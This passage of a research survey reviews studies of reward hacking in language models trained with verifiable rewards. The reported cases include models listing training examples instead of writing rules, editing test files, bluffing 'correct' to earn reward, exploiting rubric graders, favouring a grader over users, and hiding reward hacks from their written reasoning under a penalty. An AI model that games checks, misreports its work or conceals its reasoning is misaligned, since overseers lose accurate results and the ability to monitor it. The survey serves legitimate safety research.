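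Making all solutions more alike, whether right or wrong, nearly eliminated the improvement. On four of the tests, average accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training and 49.7% for the version restricted to correct solutions. The benefit seems to depend on using the verifier to select which states to align.

Wang and colleagues did not run a dedicated test for over-optimisation, in which training pushes a measure so far that the result gets worse, but they did compare different weights for the extra alignment term. Accuracy on the four tests was 43.8% at half the chosen weight, 49.7% at the chosen weight, 40.4% at five times that weight and 35.9% at ten times, where training broke down. Too much weight on alignment is clearly harmful, although a large extra term can disrupt training whatever it measures. Accuracy also declined after 160 to 200 updates, with or without the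 extra term, and the main results use the best checkpoint from each run. Because the gain depends so much on a single weight, the experiment needs to be repeated with other random seeds.

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, trained a separate scorer with 46 million parameters. It reads the model's hidden states and attention maps, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. The scorer learned to rate correct solutions to a question above incorrect ones. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and adds a fraction of the difference to the usual advantage.

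Adding the scorer raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right by an average of 2.88 percentage points. Average accuracy per attempt improved less, rising from 45.5% to 45.7% with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Han and colleagues update the scorer during training because the model's attention patterns drift. Updating also makes the scorer harder to exploit than a fixed one, which the model did exploit in the Intuitor test. A direct test for over-optimisation would be to freeze the scorer, give it more weight, and check whether the internal score keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

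### The same problems with a verifier

Experiments that replace the verifier with confidence show what optimising confidence does to a model. They don't show that ordinary RLVR optimises confidence, because the researchers chose it as the reward. If only right answers earn reward, as in ordinary RLVR, the mean push towards the right answer is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. In the ten-problem example, this is 0.24 at both 0.6 and 0.4, so accuracy climbs towards 100% on all ten problems, including the three where voting drove it to zero.

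Ordinary RLVR makes models more confident. Zhang and colleagues note that entropy falls as accuracy rises, and He and colleagues found that it fell more slowly with reference answers than with voting. After ordinary GRPO, Zhao and colleagues' model was also more self-certain on correct answers than on incorrect ones, though the difference was clearer with Intuitor. A model that was only learning to solve problems would also become more confident, so these results don't establish that the models had come to pursue confidence itself.

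The verifier can't correct a model's confidence on problems the model never solves in training, but training on other problems can still change that confidence through shared parameters. If ordinary RLVR strengthens a misleading signal, the effect is likely to appear on these unsolved problems. Researchers could measure the model's confidence in its wrong answers to them before and after training, and check whether that confidence rises faster than accuracy.

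## Training a model on a checker that can be fooled

When a model is trained on its own confidence, its own judgement sets the reward. An ordinary verifier is separate from the model, but it also makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an audit of mathematics verifiers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the reference answer but written differently. Other verifiers accept answers they should reject. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could delay learning, halt it early or make it collapse, and that a verifier's overall error rate was a poor guide to which would happen. The most harmful errors are probably wrong acceptances that a model can trigger at will, because each one makes the model more likely to trigger another.

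### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied problems about toy trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the problem and checks the labels, rather than comparing the rule with a reference answer. A list of the eastbound trains also passes this check, although it can't be used to label new trains.

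To separate real rules from lists of names, the researchers checked each answer again on a copy of the problem in which every train and car had a new name but kept its colour, length and load. A real rule still gives the right labels, but a list of names fails because the names no longer occur. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The table gives results for 1,000 problems in four tiers of difficulty, counting an answer as solved only if it passed the renamed check.

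| Model | Solved, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained by RLVR. The results suggest this, but they are uneven across models. GPT-5 nano produced almost three-quarters of the shortcuts, and two Olmo 3 models produced none despite RLVR training. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Three of the eight models without RLVR wrote valid logic only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass either check. The comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 is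 cleaner, because the later model had the same kind of training with a longer RLVR phase, but it is based on only 13 shortcuts.

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the problems, which fits the researchers' suggestion that models fall back on a list when they can't find a rule. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. On the hardest tier, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort and 59 at high effort, but its real solutions rose from about 20 to 110, so the extra effort did not go mainly into gaming the check. Some of GPT-5's answers were written as rules but only named individual cars. Helff and colleagues see this as possible concealment, but the task asked for a rule, and a model trying to comply might write the same thing.

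For causal evidence, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with a stricter verifier that tested answers on the renamed trains. With the usual verifier, scores on the original check and the renamed-train check rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed-train score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

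The comparison covers only one run with each verifier on one type of problem, but the two runs differed only in the verifier. The stricter verifier closes only one loophole. A long rule that picked out each train by its combination of colours would pass both checks and still miss the pattern. The test also uses only the models' answers, so it can't show whether a model that lists trains judges the list to be a good rule.

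### Solving and cheating, counted separately

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure real success exactly. The model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. It can rewrite both the file containing the problem and the file containing the tests. The training reward depends on whether the tests pass. A separate score, which the model never receives, records whether its expression solves the original problem. The model cheats when it passes the tests without solving the original problem.

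The researchers first trained eight models directly by RLVR. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then tried a common preparatory step, training a model to copy solutions by a stronger model, here OpenAI's o4-mini, before RLVR. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and those solutions passed too, so the researchers unintentionally included fewer than 200 cheats, about 1.2% of the examples.

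After copying these solutions, the models still hardly ever cheated, but RLVR made several of them start within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had resisted cheating before, cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this depended on the few cheating examples among the copied solutions. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

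One per cent of cheats in the training examples can be enough to make a model cheat, but the amount needed depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a further test with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, one of those smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, cheated about 80% of the time at every level. A small Qwen model cheated only 19% of the time at the 5% level and about half the time at the 10% and 20% levels.

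The o4-mini examples seem to have taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. It interfered with the tests, whereas a smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat through RLVR alone changed the problem. As cheating became more common, some models also stopped using correct methods they had used before.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models ordinary programming problems with some tests visible and others hidden. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had just been fitted to them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be cheating rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after the copying stage and reached 17% after RLVR. The models were not using the same trick as in the arithmetic task, and the researchers infer that they had learned a general tendency to exploit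 whatever earns reward. Alternatively, long training on a number game may have made them worse programmers. Fewer of their honest solutions would then pass the visible tests, so cheating solutions would make up a larger share of the ones that passed.

### Rewards unrelated to the answer

In Countdown-Code, RLVR amplified a habit the models had picked up from a few examples. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training can also amplify habits from pretraining, even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH500, with five different rewards.

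| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance (half of all solutions, at random) | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models mostly gained little from the wrong-answer and random rewards, or got worse. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

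Qwen often wrote its reasoning as computer code, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, whichever spurious reward it received. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards raised accuracy by about twice that, so the training must have changed something else too.

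Random rewards can change what a model does, which is surprising because they give every kind of solution an average advantage of zero. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's cap on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, for example, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, but penalties can still lower it. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 90% can't reach it, because 20% more would be 108%. The cap therefore removes some of the upward pushes on rare tokens but not on common ones, so random rewards gradually make common habits more common.

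This explanation is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to contaminated data, meaning that the model had seen test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that retrieve memorised answers, but it assumes that the model had seen any question whose answer changes from wrong to right during training, which is part of what it sets out to explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in this and similar papers with official results for the same models. A starting score that is too low makes any later improvement look larger, and Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's initial score depended heavily on the prompt. The effect may also depend on the model's stage of training, since *Probe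 with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that models in a single Olmo 2 family responded differently to random rewards at different stages.

Whichever explanation is right, neither higher accuracy nor a stronger internal quality signal after RLVR proves that the model learned from the content of the reward. If a probe predicts correctness more accurately after RLVR, researchers could train another copy of the model with random rewards to test whether the verifier's rewards caused the improvement. This control would make tests of the third claim, that reinforcement learning creates or strengthens the signal, much more convincing.

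### Graders that follow a rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no single answer to match, so developers often reward them using a rubric that lists what a good response to a particular question should contain. A language model decides which criteria the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

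With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score soon levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On responses from the untrained model, the grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all scientific ones. Training had concentrated the model's gains where the grader made mistakes, much as repeated search concentrated on the errors of the cue that is right 90% of the time.

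The stronger grader reduced the problem. The share of rejected new credits stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and did not trend upwards. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or accepting a related point instead of the required one.

A better grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the stronger grader, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, so a model could raise its score by writing longer responses with more claims, some of them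 false. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation and did not test it by changing the rubrics.

They also found a useful signal in the trained model's own probabilities. They had the model write responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, the narrowing tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, although the training score kept rising. The model's probabilities thus contained evidence that further reward was no longer improving its responses. But the measure compares two ways of prompting the model, and nothing suggests that the model itself uses it to judge its work.

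The study has one run for each combination of grader and subject, and its reference panel also consists of language models, which could make the same errors as the graders. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this problem by giving the grader biases they chose, so they know exactly which credits are undeserved and can identify when the exploitation begins.

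### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

These experiments all measure a model's outputs. Testing whether its internal signals follow the grader or the truth requires a case where the two clearly disagree. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) constructed one in *Honesty Is a Race*. In their programming version, the model decides whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. Tests can't prove a program correct, so training rewards the answer "correct" without checking it. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct", and this always earns the reward.

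Suppose the bluff earns a reward of b, a confirmed bug earns r, and a fraction p of the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed. An honest attempt then earns pr on average. In a group that contains both kinds of answer, GRPO favours bluffing if b is greater than pr and honest attempts if pr is greater than b. Honest attempts should therefore survive when pr/b is above 1. One model started with p = 0.77. If b and r are both 1, the ratio is 0.77 and bluffing should win. If r is raised to 1.5 and b stays at 1, the ratio is about 1.16 and honest attempts should survive.

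Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in wholesale bluffing. Just below 1 the result was less certain, because the model could get better at demonstrating errors before bluffing took over. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs on logic puzzles became less honest at first and then recovered, giving the honest answer to 68% to 85% of the problems where bluffing was possible. Four control runs that rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate, all collapsed into bluffing. Very high ratios caused a different problem, with two code models calling about half of correct programs buggy at a ratio of 3.

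The same comparison helps explain why models in Countdown-Code abandoned correct methods. Cheating earned reward on almost any problem, while an honest attempt earned it only when the model could solve the problem. This could happen even if the model never mistook a cheat for a solution.

### What the hidden states keep

Bottman and Oblomkov used their logic puzzles to study the internals of the bluffing models. In each puzzle, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and it was rewarded for answering "it follows" even without a valid proof. They trained a probe on the model before reinforcement learning to separate statements that follow from statements that don't, then applied it without retraining to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

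The probe still usually ranked statements that followed above those that did not, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores of statements that did not follow had risen, so with its original cutoff the probe classified between 55% and 98% of them as following, in line with the models' false answers. In runs where the model ended up honest, the probe's accuracy with the same cutoff was between 91% and 99.6%.

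The probe's scores therefore still ranked true claims above false ones, but they shifted overall towards the answer that earned reward. A model that compared such a score with a fixed threshold would accept false claims that it could still tell apart from true ones. The shift may also have occurred because the probe partly read the verdict the model was about to give, since these models begin their responses with the verdict. In addition, the probe tests for a fact about the problem, and a model might represent that fact accurately while misjudging its own solution.

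Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and others in which a probe retrained after RLVR could still separate code that exploited the tests from code that didn't. Probes that aren't retrained are less reliable. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the direction that separates reasoning from memorised answers before and after GRPO. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A probe that fails after training may therefore be using an outdated direction, even though the model still contains the information.

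Hidden states can also predict the feedback used in training. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), probes classified feedback as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy. That accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model represents the feedback itself or only the text features that the feedback favoured. A more direct test for reasoning models would be to train one on the toy trains with the usual verifier and track the scores of a probe for real solutions during training. If the probe's scores for lists rose to match its scores for real rules, the verifier's mistake would have become part of the model's quality signal.

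### Planted objectives

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, most of them at Anthropic, comes closest to demonstrating a hidden proxy objective. They taught a language model to please a flawed reward model. According to a brief description in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, they trained the model on synthetic documents that gave it beliefs about what reward models prefer, and it then behaved accordingly. It even exploited biases it had never been trained to exploit, and auditors managed to uncover the objective. This suggests that a language model can pursue a proxy as a general aim, beyond a list of learned tricks. But the researchers planted the objective deliberately, so the experiment can't show that ordinary RLVR would create one.

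Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to detect such an aim by changing what a model believes about its grader.

1. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer the opposite one. The styles, such as single or double quotation marks, have no right answer.
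2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses a given style.
4. If the style changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader against users.

They first tried this on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

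### Following the grader without being taught to

The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Nobody had planted an objective in this model. On average across 14 programming evaluations, its behaviour favoured the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the results changed little.

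In another test, the model could keep a promise to be honest only by leaving a task unfinished. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

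The model behaved as though its goal was the grader's approval itself. It had information about what its developers wanted and about what the grader rewarded, and it usually followed the grader. If it had used the grader's verdict only as an estimate of what people wanted, it would have dropped the verdict when the documents showed that the two differed. This evidence is limited because the documents may also have changed other beliefs, the promise test compared only two versions of one model, and models sometimes recognise such tests and answer strategically.

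Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic's findings about hidden states in Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represents easily exploited tasks differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and this difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. These findings parallel the first three of the five claims, since a signal is present, affects behaviour and grows with training. But the signal concerns an external grader, and a model could predict that grader perfectly without having a misleading sense of its own solution's quality.

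### Exploiting a checker or misjudging a solution

A model that exploits a checker and a model that misjudges its own work can submit the same wrong answer, but they should respond differently to new information. If a model lists trains only because lists earn reward, it should look for a real rule once it believes that the grader will use new trains. A model that has come to regard the list as a good rule should mostly keep listing them. Their hidden states should differ too, because the exploiting model would still separate good solutions from bad ones. The late version of o3 and the bluffing logic models look more like exploiters, although the upward shift in the probe's scores may not fit this interpretation.

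There is some evidence of misjudgement in training that rewards only the final result. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) measured a model's entropy at the tokens where its choice mattered most. The average started at about 1.6 and fell throughout training, but it fell faster in wrong solutions and ended lower than in right ones. The model had become surer of its critical choices when it was wrong. Exploiting the verifier would not explain this, because the wrong solutions earned nothing. But as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly those on which it makes the same mistake every time, which could lower the entropy of wrong solutions without changing how the model judges any given problem. Low entropy also shows only that the model is sure what to write next, and it may be sure of the next step in a method it would doubt if asked.

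A model that exploits the checker might also come to misjudge solutions, because being rewarded for thousands of lists could teach it that a list is a good answer. Researchers could test this by training a model on the exploitable checker, convincing it that a stricter check will follow, and then asking it to choose between a list and a real rule. If it still chose the list, it would have adopted the checker's mistaken standard as its own.

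## Observation of models at work: persuasive errors, calibration and expert review

In everyday use, the last check on a model's solution is often a human reader with too little time to verify every line. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that experienced mathematicians get an impression of how convincing an argument is from its "smell" before they check its steps, perhaps without being aware of what they are responding to. An argument smells good partly because it seems to explain its result, by showing where the difficulty lies, which step overcomes it and which parts are routine. Such an argument is also more likely to survive a small mistake, such as a wrong sign, because a reader who understands the strategy can see how to repair it.

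The test works because people with poor intuition for a subject tend to write proofs with visible faults. It is less reliable for language models, because their training makes their text resemble correct human proofs even when the argument is unsound. A polished proof can therefore contain an elementary blunder. Correct proofs can also have visible faults. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-verified proofs, but some of the steps were redundant or inexplicable. Klowden and Tao also expect "odorless" proofs, which are correct and well presented but give the reader little insight.

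Correct AI proofs differ from human ones in what they cite and how much they spell out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, then compared which definitions, axioms and earlier results each proof cited. They measured overlap as the number of citations two proofs shared, divided by the number of distinct citations across both. It averaged about 0.68 between runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.37 between those runs and the proofs in a standard English edition. Much of the difference is in what the writer spells out, since about 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's route at a different level of detail. Still, a reader whose intuition for errors comes from human proofs may be less reliable on AI proofs, even correct ones.

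### Expert verdicts on AI proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade AI proofs of research-level results. They collected ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness also relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

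Two or three specialists reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict. "Essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" both counted as passes.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
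| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

(ProofCouncil has nine solutions because a technical fault prevented it from answering one problem.)

Of the 39 solutions, 17 (44%) passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Almost half of the rejected solutions came from Momus, whose developers reported faults that had corrupted parts of its run. Without Momus, the pass rate was 55%. The test used the public models of May 2026, and later models make fewer mistakes, at least on easier material. In the Euclid experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made seven to ten errors in each run of 465 proofs, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made none.

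The referees repeatedly noticed that solutions covered routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest step. On a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem. On a probability problem, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both relied on lemmas that were not in the sources they cited, and one of the lemmas was false. Another ChatGPT solution was clearly written, but at the crucial point it gave only a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works.

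The most deceptive error was probably in ChatGPT's solution to a problem about random processes. The solution cited a theorem as holding everywhere, but the theorem holds only *almost everywhere*, a technical term that allows exceptions. The problem was difficult because of those exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would find this mistake hard to isolate.

At least five of the 19 rejected solutions presented a serious gap as though it were settled. This is only a rough indication of how convincing the wrong proofs were, because the referees were not asked to rate that, and specialists looking for errors did find these gaps. Bad writing was not a reliable sign of error. Referees found two correct solutions to a problem about lattices hard to follow or poorly written, and one referee called a correct solution in topology the "least like a mathematician".

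Other rejected solutions stated that they were incomplete. On the problem about random processes, the UCLA harness's solution stated that the main point was unproved, while the solution from ChatGPT on its own was presented as a complete proof. Both systems used the same underlying model, but ChatGPT's prompt had told it not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged it to claim one. With only one solution from each system, the difference could also be due to chance.

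When a model checks its own work, the errors that remain may be more persuasive. The model can fix the mistakes it notices, so the ones left are those it missed or ignored. If the reader responds to similar cues, the reader will tend to miss those mistakes too.

### Changes of course in the middle of a solution

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models give better answers when they write "wait" and switch to another method, which can look like insight. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and examined more than a million solutions from different stages of training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way.

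To detect a change of strategy, they first searched for cues such as "wait" and "actually". GPT-4o then classified whether the model had really switched approaches, and doubtful cases counted as no change. On mathematics, its labels agreed well with those of human raters, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Only 6.31% of the solutions contained a change of strategy. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.57% of the solutions with a change were right, compared with 16.44% of those without. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model changed strategy most often on Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, this gap of 18 percentage points shrank to about 8, so problem difficulty accounts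 for more than half of it. On crosswords, there was no reliable difference.

People solving short puzzles showed the opposite pattern. Their sudden insights were right more often than the answers they worked out step by step.

The lower accuracy does not prove that changing course did harm, because a model that changed course only when its attempt was already failing would often end up wrong even if the change improved its chances. The researchers therefore also ran the model again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", to force it to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

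The benefit was larger where the model's token probabilities had been more spread out in the first run. On mathematics, however, the model was less likely to change strategy on its own in such cases. The spread was therefore a useful sign of when to reconsider, but the model's spontaneous changes did not follow it. Because the comparison was with the first run, some of the gain may come from having another attempt rather than from what the added sentence said.

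Most of these results come from one small model. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 is less accurate after it changes strategy, but it puts the rate of such changes at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. This is not a sound basis for extending the findings to large reasoning models.

### Reasoning that lags behind the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to estimate, at successive points in a chain of thought, which of four options the model would finally choose.

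- A probe read the hidden states up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- A second language model read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods could often predict the final answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. In one example, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-reading model improved together, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer. This difference between the question sets was much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

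Expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the general-knowledge questions, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a backtrack when the probe had been highly confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other solutions. This ratio of about two to one does not support the abstract's claim that such turning points occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. The timing of reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's prediction was also inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1, they tended to follow a shift on the general-knowledge questions but not on the science ones, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before it. These patterns changed with the length of the window the researchers used.

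The probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong, so it doesn't measure solution quality. But its predictions can show whether a commitment to an answer responds to evidence. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for an older version. The model's text then changed to reflect that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. In this case, a strong commitment behaved like an estimate rather than a goal, because it gave way to contrary evidence. A single example can't show how often that happens.

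### Confidence as a trait of the model

Asking a model how sure it is may not help much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45 and state their confidence in each match. The task was deliberately misleading, because the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual. The table shows the results when the models had no information about where the texts came from.

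| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The most accurate model was less confident than four of the others, and the least accurate was the most confident. In five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. Stated confidence therefore depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matches its accuracy, but it would also do so if the model gave every answer 64% confidence.

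After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. This plausibly explained the error, but being able to explain it was not associated with better judgement or lower confidence.

The evidence is narrow because Lee tested only three texts on one topic, chosen so that the usual association between style and age would fail. A model can check much more in mathematics, so its confidence may be more informative there. Lee also cites a 2026 study in which Xie and others attribute overconfidence to reward-based training and find that supervised training tends to produce calibrated confidence. That would support the third claim, that reinforcement learning shapes the signal, although DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning.

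### A penalty on written reasoning

Ordinary RLVR rewards the answer, so a model has no direct incentive to write down what its answer depends on. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the reward favours relevant, mostly accurate reasoning because it helps produce right answers, but does not favour brevity or clarity. They also cite Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning at first made written reasoning more faithful but then stopped improving it.

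Rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning can make reward hacking worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong.

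Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

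The run concerned shortcuts that exploit a grader, and a penalty might affect misjudgements of quality differently. A penalised model can stop describing a deliberate shortcut, but it may never write down its mistaken sense that a proof is going well, with or without a penalty.

### One wrong proof, several possible causes

The referees could not have told from the text alone why ChatGPT invented a theorem in metric geometry. The model may have judged the citation sound, following a quality signal that was wrong. It may have judged the citation doubtful but written the proof anyway because the prompt required a complete one. Or it may have made no assessment at that point and produced the kind of sentence that often appears there in a paper.

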